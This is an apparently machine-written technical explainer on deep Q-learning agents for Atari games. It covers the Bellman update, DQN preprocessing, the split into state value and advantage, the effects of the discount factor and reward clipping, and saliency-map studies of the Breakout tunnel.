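# What Value Networks in Deep Q-Learning Agents Represent

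## How a deep Q-learning agent learns values and chooses actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards and penalties instead of labelled examples. Deep Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method. The agent uses a neural network that takes in the current situation and outputs one number for each available action, estimating how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action now. The agent then takes the action with the highest number. The method became well known for playing games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) trained a separate network, called a deep Q-network or DQN, on each of 49 games. The agent got more than 75% of a professional human tester's score on 29 of them.

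A high score shows that the agent's value estimates are good enough to play by, but not what information they are based on. A value cue is anything visible on the screen that predicts reward, whether or not it causes any. The position of a ball, the movements of an opponent, the scenery and the digits of a score counter can all be value cues. Finding out which cues a network relies on, and whether they matter for play, requires understanding in some detail how training works.

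### Return and the Q-learning update

Play runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and arrives in the next state. What it tries to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards, each weighted less the later it comes:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 (Mnih and colleagues used 0.99) that multiplies a reward's weight for each further step of delay. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting greedily afterwards, that is, always taking the action with the highest Q-value. True Q-values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

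$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ ranges over the actions available there, the star marks the true optimal values, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over any randomness in the game. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Q-learning turns this condition into a rule for correcting estimates. After each step the agent moves its old estimate part of the way towards the right-hand side:

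$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. Suppose the estimate for some action is 2, the action brings a reward of 1, and the best estimate in the next state is 3. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. The old estimate was 1.97 too low, and with $\alpha$ = 0.1 it rises to 2.197. The rule adjusts the prediction to match what followed the action and contains no term for why the reward came.

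### From a table of values to a network

For a small game, a table could hold a value for each state and action. An Atari agent's input has 28,224 pixel values, so the agent rarely sees exactly the same input twice and needs a network with adjustable weights $\theta$ instead of a table. Value cues matter here because the network gives similar values to states that share whatever features it has learned to rely on, whereas a table treats every state separately.

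DQN training adjusts the weights to shrink a squared error, the loss:

$$L_i(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim U(D)}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta_i^-) - Q(s,a;\theta_i)\right)^2\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the same error as in the update rule, with $\theta_i$ denoting the network's weights at update $i$. If the episode ends at that step, the target is only $r$. In games with a life counter, Mnih and colleagues also treated the loss of a life as the end of an episode during training. The symbols $D$ and $\theta_i^-$ are new in this formula.

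$D$ is the replay buffer, which stores past steps, each with its state, action, reward and next state. $U(D)$ means that training draws steps from the buffer uniformly at random. The buffer held the most recent million frames, and each update used 32 samples. Learning from consecutive steps in order is inefficient because they are nearly alike. The agent's current behavior also skews the data it learns from, so an agent that currently favors moving left will mostly collect experience from the left of the screen. Drawing at random from a long history reduces both problems.

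The weights $\theta_i^-$ belong to the target network, an older copy of the Q-network that training replaces with a current copy every $C$ updates. Without it, an update that raised the value of an action would often also raise the values in the next state, which is very similar. That would raise the target too, and the estimates could diverge. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) had already used the replay buffer on seven games, but it had no separate target network.

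During training, the agent picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ so that it also learns about actions other than the greedy one. This probability fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. In the 2015 tests $\varepsilon$ was 0.05, so even a "greedy" agent acted at random about one step in twenty.

### What the network receives

The games run inside an emulator. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software that turns each game into a reinforcement learning problem. The software outputs a 160-by-210-pixel colour screen 60 times a second and accepts up to 18 joystick actions. The reward is typically the change in score from one frame to the next.

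In the 2015 set-up, the program first takes the brighter of each pixel's values in the current and previous frames, because some games draw certain objects only on alternate frames. It then converts the picture to grey, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the four most recent results as input to the network. The stack shows whether the ball in *Breakout* is going up or down, which a single picture cannot show. The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it until the next choice. *Frame Skipping and Preprocessing for Deep Q-Networks on Atari 2600 Games* (2016) explains from replication code that the stack contains only these every-fourth frames and that successive stacks overlap. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), which uses much the same scheme, puts the history at 16 game frames, or roughly a quarter of a second. Nothing older can influence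 the network unless the screen keeps a record of it, such as a score counter.

The stack passes through three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to pick up local patterns, and then through a layer of 512 units, each connected to every output of the previous layer. The last layer has one output per valid action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. A single pass therefore gives the Q-values of all valid actions in a state.

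During training, the reward is the change in score, clipped so that any gain counts as +1 and any loss as −1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is not the same objective as the original game score. The reward number is never an input to the network. The abstract of the 2015 paper describes the agent as "receiving only the pixels and the game score as inputs", but this refers to the whole agent, including its training. In their methods section, Mnih and colleagues say that only the state goes into the network; the reward appears only in the loss, as $r$. Disconnecting the reward signal after training would therefore not change how the agent plays. However, most games also print the score on the screen, so the network does receive the score as part of the pixels.

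The 2013 preprocessing removes the score digits in some games, while the 2015 version keeps them. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues shrank each frame to 110 by 84 and then cropped it to an 84 by 84 region that "roughly captures the playing area", because the graphics-card code they used for convolutions expected square images. The crop removed 26 of the 110 rows, almost a quarter of the screen's height, along with the score in games that print it there. The 2015 methods describe no crop. They rescale the whole frame to a square, so the score stays in. The 2016 blog post reaches the same conclusion from the replication code and calls it "a bit odd", since its author had expected a crop to be better.

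Preprocessing varied in later work. The 2019 benchmark resizes the frame without mentioning a crop, while *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) notes that its preprocessing removes the visible score in most games. So the claim that "DQN reads the score" makes sense only if the preprocessing leaves the score in the frame.

### State value and advantage

Mnih and colleagues give an example from *Pong* that shows Q-values can contain information about both how well the game is going and which action to take. While the ball was on its way to the agent's paddle, the network assigned every action a value of about 0.7, so the values reflected how well the game was going but contained almost no information about what to do. A moment later, the value of "up" was still high, but the value of "down" had fallen to −0.9 because moving down would miss the ball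 and lose a point.

An action's Q-value is the sum of a state value and an advantage. For a greedy agent, the state value is $V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$, which is the same for all actions in a state. The advantage is the remainder, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones.

Only the advantage matters for the choice. Take a state with two actions worth 4 and 5. The state value is 5, the advantages are −1 and 0, and the agent takes the action worth 5. Now put something on the screen that makes the network add 2 to both estimates. They become 6 and 7. The state value has risen to 7, the advantages are still −1 and 0, and the agent does what it would have done anyway. In general, for any amount $c(s)$ that does not depend on the action,

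$$\arg\max_a\,[\,Q(s,a) + c(s)\,] = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

where $\arg\max$ picks out the action with the highest value. A value cue can therefore have a large effect on a network's outputs and none at all on the agent's behaviour in that state.

The cancellation is exact only if the cue raises the value of every action equally, and even small inequalities may change which action the agent chooses. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) measured the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions in *Seaquest*, for an agent trained with Double DQN, a variant that corrects a tendency to overestimate action values. The gap averaged about 0.04, against an average state value of about 15. A cue that raised the second-best action's value by 0.05 more than the best action's would reverse a typical choice, though the difference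 would look negligible next to the state value.

A cue that adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state doesn't affect the choice in that state, but it can affect the choice one step earlier through training, because the target for an action includes the discounted value of the state it leads to. Suppose a cue adds 2 to every action's value in state $s'$, and that in the preceding state "left" leads to $s'$ while "right" leads to a state without the cue. With a discount factor of 0.99, the cue raises the training target for "left" by 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and leaves the target for "right" unchanged, so over many updates the agent would come to favour "left". If both actions led to states with the cue, both targets would rise equally and the cue would not affect the choice. Adding the same cue to the screen of an agent that has finished training would not change its behaviour.

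Wang and colleagues built the split into the network. Their dueling architecture has one stream of layers for the state value and another for the advantages, and adds them to get Q-values. Addition alone does not determine the split, because adding a constant to one stream and subtracting it from the other gives the same Q-values. They therefore subtract the average advantage, which preserves the ranking of actions, but the "value" stream no longer exactly equals the state value defined above. The agent can choose an action by running only the advantage stream.

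### How a critic differs from a Q-network

Many of the best-known studies of what game-playing agents represent examined actor-critic agents, most often trained with A2C (advantage actor-critic) or PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The actor is a policy that takes in the screen and outputs a probability for each action. The critic is a value network with a single output, an estimate of the return from the current state if the agent keeps following its present policy. During training, this estimate serves as a baseline, and the update makes the actor more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than the critic predicted. After training, the critic could be deleted without changing how the agent plays. A Q-learning agent has no separate actor, so it still needs its value network to select actions after training.

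An actor's actions can conflict with its critic's value estimates. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a PPO agent on CoinRun, a Procgen platform game with computer-generated levels. During training, the coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. They then tested the agent with a wall it could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, yet the actor walked through it all 114 times it got there. If the critic's values had determined the agent's actions, it would have stayed at the wall or come back to it.

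The actor and critic often share one network, but when each has its own, they also carry different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared shared and separate networks in PPO agents on Procgen. With separate networks, the critic's internal features carried 48% less information about which action the agent had taken between two moments, and the actor's carried 23% more. A Q-network cannot specialise in this way because the same outputs must both predict return and rank the actions.

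A critic and a Q-network both learn by reducing the error in a prediction of return. If a critic relies on some cue to estimate value, that is a fair reason to suspect that a Q-network with the same screen and rewards would too, but not proof, because their training data and targets differ. This inference covers only state value. A critic doesn't estimate the advantages of individual actions, so evidence from a critic alone cannot show that a cue would change how a Q-network ranks actions.

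### Three meanings of "the network represents X"

People mean different things when they say that a network "represents" the ball or the score. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the word's uses in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science by whether an internal state only carries information, carries it in a form that the rest of the system could use, or actually has an effect downstream. For game-playing agents, it helps to distinguish three slightly different claims: that X is readable, that X is used, and that X is pursued.

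X is **readable** if someone can recover it from the network's activations, the numbers its internal units take on for a given input. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict X from the activations. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses a tiny network to show that a probe can succeed even when the network's output doesn't depend on the unit being probed. The network takes three digits $i$, $j$ and $k$ and has three internal units, which compute $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. For the digits 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit will recover $i+j$ perfectly, but changing that unit's value would leave the output at 9.

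X is **used** if it makes a difference to the network's output. The direct test is to intervene by deliberately changing the network's activations, or the game's state or display, and observing the effect. A saliency map, a heatmap of how strongly each part of the input affects an output, is easier to produce but gives less direct evidence. Baker and colleagues describe how researchers replaced frogs' worms with cardboard cutouts of the same general shape and movement. The frogs' hunting did not change, which suggests that they use only features the cutouts share with worms. Baker and colleagues also warn that this inference fails if the animal relies on different mechanisms in unnatural conditions. The same problem arises when someone edits an Atari screen into something the game could never produce. Given the arithmetic above, a test on a Q-network also needs to establish whether X changes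 only the state value or changes which action has the highest value.

**Pursued** means that the agent acts in order to bring X about. This is a claim about the agent's behaviour, and it may be false even if the network uses X heavily. A *Pong* agent uses the ball's position, but it would be strange to say that it plays in order to get the ball to some particular place. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test. An agent intends an outcome if another action would become just as good once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. Destroying the car was a side-effect, since he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed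 regardless. For the *Pong* agent, one would check whether "up" would still be better than "down" if the ball were certain to come back whatever the agent pressed.

This test is harder to apply to a trained Q-network than to Bob. Ward and colleagues can infer intentions from behaviour only by assuming that the agent adapts well when circumstances change, and a network with fixed weights may keep pressing "up" simply because its training didn't cover the new arrangement. One could also object that DQN can't have intentions because it is model-free, meaning that it learns values without learning to predict what the game will do next. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that acting with intent doesn't require planning, only a belief that the action makes the outcome more likely, but concedes that "belief" may be too strong a word for an agent with no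 model of its world. It seems safer to define pursuit by behaviour, so that an agent pursues X if its choices keep leading to X across many changes to the game, including when X no longer brings reward.

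## What a Q-value measures under a given discount factor

Even if every output of a Q-network equalled the true Q-value, the outputs would still differ from the number of points the agent could expect to score. The discount factor shrinks later rewards, clipping changes the size of rewards, and the programmer decides what counts as the end of an episode. Changing any of these can change which action is best in the same game. So when a network's outputs seem unaffected by some late consequence, they may still be correct estimates of its target.

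### The effective horizon

A reward that arrives $n$ decisions from now enters the return with weight $\gamma^n$. If the agent got a reward of 1 at every step forever, its return would be

$$S = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$$

A reward of 1 at every step has the discounted sum $S = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots$. Multiplying $S$ by $\gamma$ gives the same series without its first term, so $S - \gamma S = 1$ and $S = 1/(1-\gamma)$. This number is the effective horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100, so an endless stream of equal rewards, once discounted, is worth as much as 100 undiscounted ones. DQN makes 15 decisions a second, so 100 decisions take about 6.7 seconds of play.

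The horizon is a rough scale, because a reward's weight falls gradually with its distance in time. A reward 100 decisions away has a weight of 0.37. At 1,000 decisions, a little over a minute of play, the weight is about 0.00004.

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) interpret the Q-value another way in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. The discounted value of a policy equals its undiscounted value in a modified game that has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step. A DQN agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ therefore values its position in *Breakout* as if the game had a 1% chance of ending at every decision.

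### A choice that depends on the discount factor

An agent at a fork can go left and receive one reward of 1 after 10 decisions, or go right and receive three rewards of 1 after about 150.

| γ | Effective horizon (decisions) | Value of left | Value of right | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.66 | left |
| 0.997 | 333 | 0.97 | 1.91 | right |
| 1 (no discounting) | unlimited | 1 | 3 | right |

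The two options have equal value when $\gamma^{140} = 1/3$, which gives a discount factor of about 0.992. The first agent would go left even if its network predicted all three rewards exactly, so going left doesn't show that the network failed to detect the rewards on the right.

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that discounting doesn't change the ranking of policies if the only reward comes at the end of an episode of fixed length $H$, because it multiplies every policy's value by the same factor $\gamma^H$. If episodes can end early, the agent may prefer a quick success to a slower but more likely one.

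With penalties, discounting biases the agent the other way, toward delay. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with positions 0 to 5 in a row and the goal at 5. From position 0, the five steps to the goal carry penalties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while pushing against the wall at 0 carries a penalty of 1 each time. Without discounting, the penalties total 15 for the trip and grow without limit for staying forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, they total about 11.4 for the trip and only 10 for staying forever, so the optimal agent never leaves. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are about 14.6 and 100, so it goes to the goal.

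### Skiing

In the Atari game *Skiing*, the player steers downhill through gates as fast as possible. Each missed gate adds five seconds, but the game applies these penalties only at the end of the run. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) estimates that learning the game requires a discount factor of at least about $1 - 1/500 = 0.998$. At 0.99, a five-second penalty 500 decisions away has the same weight as an immediate penalty of 0.03 seconds. The equivalent immediate penalty is 1.8 seconds at 0.998 and 4.8 seconds at 0.9999.

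Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) built Agent57, the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. Agent57 descends from DQN and still mostly chooses the action with the highest Q-value, but it adds a memory, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and the previous reward as a network input. It learns Q-values for 32 settings, each of which pairs a discount factor between 0.99 and 0.9999 with a weight for the novelty bonus. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm (a method for choosing among options whose outcomes are unknown) picks one setting. The bandit learns from the undiscounted score, so the agent selects its discount factor according to how many points it earns, even though it still uses discounted values to choose actions.

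On *Skiing*, the bandit soon settled on a high discount factor. Agent57 scored −4,202.6, compared with −4,336.9 for the human benchmark, −17,098.1 for random play and −3,272 for the best possible run. It took 78 billion frames to pass the human benchmark on *Skiing*, but only 5 billion to do so on 51 other games. Badia and colleagues attribute the slow learning to the high discount factor, which makes returns vary more and so requires more data. Agent57 beat the human benchmark by only 134 points, with a reported spread of ±608, so "human level" is a fairer description than "superhuman".

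Other versions of the agent give better evidence that the discount factor mattered. R2D2, an earlier Q-learning agent without the novelty bonus, scored −10,784 in a version with a longer training window. With the discount factor fixed at 0.9999, it scored −4,596. That is slightly below the human benchmark in Badia and colleagues' table, although they write that it beats the benchmark. With a bandit choosing the discount factor, R2D2 scored −3,851, better than Agent57. Fixing the discount factor at 0.9999 in every game made R2D2 very unstable. On *Solaris*, it scored about 14,800, compared with 52,500 for the version with the longer window.

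*Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* reports an even better result on *Skiing* than Agent57's, with less than 0.1% of Agent57's computation. It also acknowledges that the comparison is unfair because the new algorithm's discount factor was tuned for the game.

### Clipped rewards, lost lives and time limits

Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 keeps DQN's targets from varying too much between games, but it replaces points with something closer to a count of scoring events. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot et al., 2018) illustrates the effect with a simplified *Bowling* in which an episode is a single throw. Under clipping, knocking down one pin earns the same reward as knocking down all ten, so any policy that always hits at least one pin is optimal. Clipping would also ruin *Skiing*, because a large final penalty would count no more than a small one.

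Rainbow, a DQN successor that clips rewards, scored 30.0 in the full game of *Bowling*. Pohlen and colleagues list a higher score, 35.2, for random play. Their agent learned from unclipped rewards and scored 216.3, compared with 161 for an average human. Comparing the two agents doesn't isolate the effect of clipping, because Pohlen and colleagues' agent also learned from a human expert's games and used a higher discount factor.

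Treating a lost life as the end of an episode removes the next state's value from the target while the game is still going. Suppose an action earns 1 point but loses a life, and the agent could expect a further return of 5 with its next life. The action is worth 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95 if the next life is counted, but DQN's target for it is 1. Pohlen and colleagues point out that this makes agents averse to risk. A Q-network trained this way may give very low values to dangerous-looking screens because its targets leave out the next life, even if dying would barely reduce the player's final score. If the remaining rewards were mostly penalties, the same rule would make dying attractive.

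Time limits raise a similar problem. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes limits that belong to the task from limits that programmers add only to give the agent more varied experience. If the limit belongs to the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. If it doesn't, the target should still include the value of the last state reached, because play could have continued.

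Pardo and colleagues trained three tabular Q-learning agents on the same grid with the same rewards. One goal was worth 50 and another 20, each move gave a reward of −1, and each episode lasted at most three steps. The standard agent treated running out of time as a terminal state and did not observe the time left. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there. The second agent received the time left as an input and stayed put when it couldn't reach a goal. The third agent still included the next state's estimated value in its update target when time ran out, and it headed for the more valuable goal from everywhere on the grid.

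In Atari games, time limits matter less than clipping or lost lives. Pardo and colleagues note that agents hardly ever reach the usual five-minute limit, which is 4,500 decisions, or 45 effective horizons at $\gamma = 0.99$. Where a time limit does matter and the agent isn't shown the time remaining, anything on the screen that tracks time can indicate it and so becomes a cue for value.

When a task has a deadline, an agent can score better with a lower discount factor. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a task in which the agent has 12 steps to collect several objects. The optimal policy under a high discount factor goes for the large reward first and runs out of time, while the optimal policy under a low one takes the small reward on the way and collects everything. Higher discount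 factors do better in another of their tasks, where a small early penalty leads to a large later reward. They conclude that the best discount factor depends on the task and could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

### Rescaled values and several horizons

Pohlen and colleagues' alternative to clipping was to leave the rewards alone and compress the Q-values with the function

$$h(z) = \text{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\right) + \varepsilon z, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01$$

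The network's training target is $h\left(r + \gamma\, h^{-1}(\max_{a'} Q(s',a'))\right)$. To compute it, the program converts the next state's value back to the ordinary scale with $h^{-1}$, discounts it, adds the reward and compresses the result with $h$. In a deterministic game, the network's ideal output is $h$ of the true Q-value. Because $h$ is increasing, it doesn't change the order of the actions' values.

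This guarantee fails when outcomes are random, because the average of compressed values is not the compressed value of the average. Suppose the last move is a choice between a certain reward of 10 and a 50% chance of 24. The gamble has the higher average reward, 12. But $h(10)$ is about 2.42 and $h(24)$ is 4.24, so the gamble's average compressed value is 2.12, and the greedy agent takes the certain 10. Many Atari experiments deliberately add randomness with "sticky actions", which repeat the previous action with a probability of 25%. Agent57 uses nearly the same function, so its outputs aren't discounted points either.

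Van Seijen and colleagues introduced their logarithmic mapping for a different purpose, to make learning work at low discount factors. They tested learners on a row of 50 positions where always going left is optimal at any discount factor. A tabular learner found this policy every time, but learners whose features each covered several neighbouring positions failed when the discount factor was low. Van Seijen and colleagues proposed that this happens because the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, varies too much in size between states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a gap 50 steps further from the reward is about 0.5% as large, so an approximation error that is harmless near the reward can reverse the choice far away. Small gaps alone didn't seem to be the cause, since multiplying the rewards by 100, and every gap with them, didn't help.

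On a logarithmic scale, each further step of delay lowers a reward's discounted value by the same amount, because $\ln \gamma^n = n \ln \gamma$. Logarithmic Q-learning learns gains and losses separately, since a negative number has no real logarithm. In the tabular case, it provably converges to the same Q-values as ordinary Q-learning, even in games with random outcomes. In a search over discount factors on six Atari games, DQN did best with 0.99 and the logarithmic version with 0.96, which gives an effective horizon of 25 decisions.

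Fedus and colleagues trained one network to predict Q-values for several discount factors at once, with a separate output for each computed from shared features. A weighted sum of these outputs approximates hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $t$ steps away has weight $1/(1+kt)$ for some constant $k$. This weight falls more slowly at long delays than $\gamma^t$ and is closer to how people and animals discount rewards. Their agent beat Rainbow on 14 of 19 Atari games. But a version that learned Q-values for all the discount factors and then acted on ordinary exponentially discounted values did about as well, so the benefit came from learning the extra predictions rather than acting on them. A probe of the shared features can therefore find information about distant rewards that has little influence on what the agent does.

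### Whether discounting defines an objective

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) went further in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, which concerns continuing tasks, those without episodes, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre. The usual definition calls a policy optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. If the agent uses a table, such a policy always exists. A network with limited capacity may be unable to represent it, and then often none of the policies the network can represent meets the definition.

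Suppose the network can represent only two policies. Policy A is worth 10 in one state and 2 in another, and policy B is worth 4 and 6 in those states. Neither is better in both states, so ranking them requires weights for the states, which the discounted definition does not supply. A ranks higher with equal weights, by 6 to 5, but B ranks higher with weights of 1/4 and 3/4, by 5.5 to 4.

The natural choice is to weight each state by the share of time a policy spends there. The discount factor then drops out of the ranking, since

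$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, v_\pi^\gamma(s) = \frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, $v_\pi^\gamma(s)$ is its discounted value there, and $\bar r(\pi)$ is its average reward per step. One might infer that Q-learning maximises average reward whatever the discount factor, but it doesn't. Naik and colleagues give an example in which one action brings a reward of 1 at once and the other brings 2 after five steps. A greedy agent switches from the first to the second as the discount factor rises. They recommend maximising average reward directly.

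Naik and colleagues exempt episodic tasks, where the total reward per episode can rank any set of policies, but they call tasks with extremely long episodes "episodic in name only". An Atari game that lasts thousands of decisions, played by an agent with a horizon of 100, is at least a borderline case. The discounted return from the start of the game could also rank any set of policies. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) lists both total reward and discounted return as standard objectives for episodic tasks, but remarks that the discounted one matches few real problems.

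Another reply is to raise the discount factor. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that for tasks of limited length, under its assumptions, any discount factor close enough to 1 gives a policy that is also optimal without discounting. Naik and colleagues had already anticipated the equivalent reply for continuing tasks. How close the discount factor must be to 1 depends on the task and isn't known in advance, and most algorithms become less stable as it approaches 1.

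According to *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023), the Bellman equation for average reward can have several solutions, and repeated updates don't always shrink the error as they do with discounting. The paper finds policies with the best average reward by solving discounted problems. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) side more with Naik and colleagues and call discounting problematic wherever the environment has no discount of its own.

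For Atari agents, the title's claim seems too strong. There are two well-defined objectives to choose from, but DQN maximises neither directly. It reduces prediction errors on situations drawn from its replay buffer, and if the network can't fit them all, the buffer's contents influence where errors remain.

*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) explains that the usual discounted policy update in actor-critic agents is not the gradient of any objective, and treats it as a biased approximation to the undiscounted gradient. A critic's discount factor is therefore weaker evidence of what its agent maximises than a Q-network's is.

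### How researchers choose the discount factor

Economists usually treat a discount factor as a fact about someone's preferences, but in reinforcement learning it is more often a setting that the programmer tunes (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). One reason to set it low is to regularise learning, which means keeping the learner from fitting accidents in its data. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.95 removes 0.04 times the next state's estimated value from every target, so errors in that estimate affect the target less. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) showed that for several related learning methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding an explicit regularisation term to the loss. How much this helps depends on the data, including its amount and distribution.

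Recent work still finds a trade-off in choosing the discount factor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) used Double DQN to tune another algorithm while it ran, and found that larger discount factors covered the task's long horizon better but made learning less stable. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026), PPO agents playing the dungeon game *NetHack* improved steadily as the discount factor rose to 0.9995, an effective horizon of 2,000 steps, but their performance collapsed above that. PPO is an actor-critic method, so the limit may differ for Q-learning, though Badia and colleagues also had trouble at 0.9999.

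*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that lowering the discount factor isn't an option when the task is long and rewards are rare. In the policies it studies, which receive a goal as input, a more distant goal gives less information about which action to take now, and the policy overfits more to irrelevant features of the current state. A DQN agent receives no such goal, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason to check whether a Q-network trained with a longer horizon relies more on features that happened to accompany reward.

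## The Breakout tunnel and how far saliency maps can be trusted

A Q-value is a single number, so it doesn't show which parts of the screen produced it. To find out, researchers usually start with a saliency map, and some of the best-known maps come from *Breakout*. In this game, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. Strong players, human or artificial, often knock a narrow tunnel through one side of the wall. The ball then passes through the tunnel and bounces between the bricks and the ceiling, scoring quickly without the paddle. When a saliency map highlights the tunnel, that alone doesn't show that the agent has learned to aim for it.

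### Ways to compute a saliency map

A Jacobian map uses the gradient of an output with respect to the pixels. For each pixel $x_p$ it shows

$$S_p = \left|\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

which is how fast the Q-value changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. One backward pass through the network gives the figure for every pixel, so the maps are cheap, but they are often hard to read. A change in the direction of the gradient also tends to produce a picture that the game would never show.

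Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one patch of the frame at a time instead and measured how much the output moved:

$$I' = I \odot (1-M) + A \odot M, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(I) - V(I')\right)^2$$

Here $I$ is the frame, $A$ is a blurred copy of it, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is largest at the chosen point and fades out around it, so only that patch is blurred. $S_V$ is the saliency of the patch for a critic's value estimate. For an actor, the same formula sums the squared changes in the scores of all the actions. This method is called perturbation saliency. Blurring the ball makes its position vague without adding a new object to the screen, as covering it with a grey square would.

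Object masking works on whole objects. A program finds, say, an enemy by matching it against a stored picture, then covers it with the background colour and compares the Q-values:

$$S_o = Q(s,a) - Q(s_{\text{without } o},\,a)$$

The result is one number per object, which is easier to interpret, but someone has to decide beforehand what counts as an object.

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the Q-value among the input pixels. It works backwards through the network, splitting each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so that the pixels' shares add up to the Q-value. For example, if a network computes $3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 6$, the gradients are 3 and 1, so a Jacobian map ranks the first pixel higher. The relevances are 3 and 6, which add up to the output of 9, so the second pixel ranks higher. Both rankings are correct, because gradients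 measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed a little, while relevances measure how much each pixel contributed to the current output.

Attention maps come from a layer inside the agent. In the PPO agents of Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, an extra layer computes a weight for each location, and the network multiplies the features there by that weight. A high weight means that the features were passed on strongly, but it doesn't show how later layers used them. The maps can also be slightly misplaced. Pham and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Pay Attention to What and Where?* that convolutional filters overlap, so stretching a small grid of weights over the screen shifts it relative to the objects. DQN's first layer has filters 8 pixels wide that move 4 pixels at a time. On an 84-pixel-wide frame, their formula gives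 an error for this layer of up to almost 4 pixels, which is more than the width of the ball.

### The tunnel in the maps

Greydanus and colleagues studied agents trained with A3C, an asynchronous version of A2C, that had a memory of earlier frames. The critic's saliency was low at first, but 20 frames later it was concentrated on the far left of the wall, where it stayed for the next 70 frames. The researchers had expected possible tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game, but concluded that the agent switches into a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. Maps made at different stages of training showed a similar pattern, with the critic's saliency gradually concentrating in the upper left corner and the actor's on the ball and paddle.

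The tunnel showed up mainly in the critic's map, which matters because the tunnel would be useful to the critic even if the actor only kept the ball in play. A burst of points usually follows a half-finished tunnel, so it predicts return very well.

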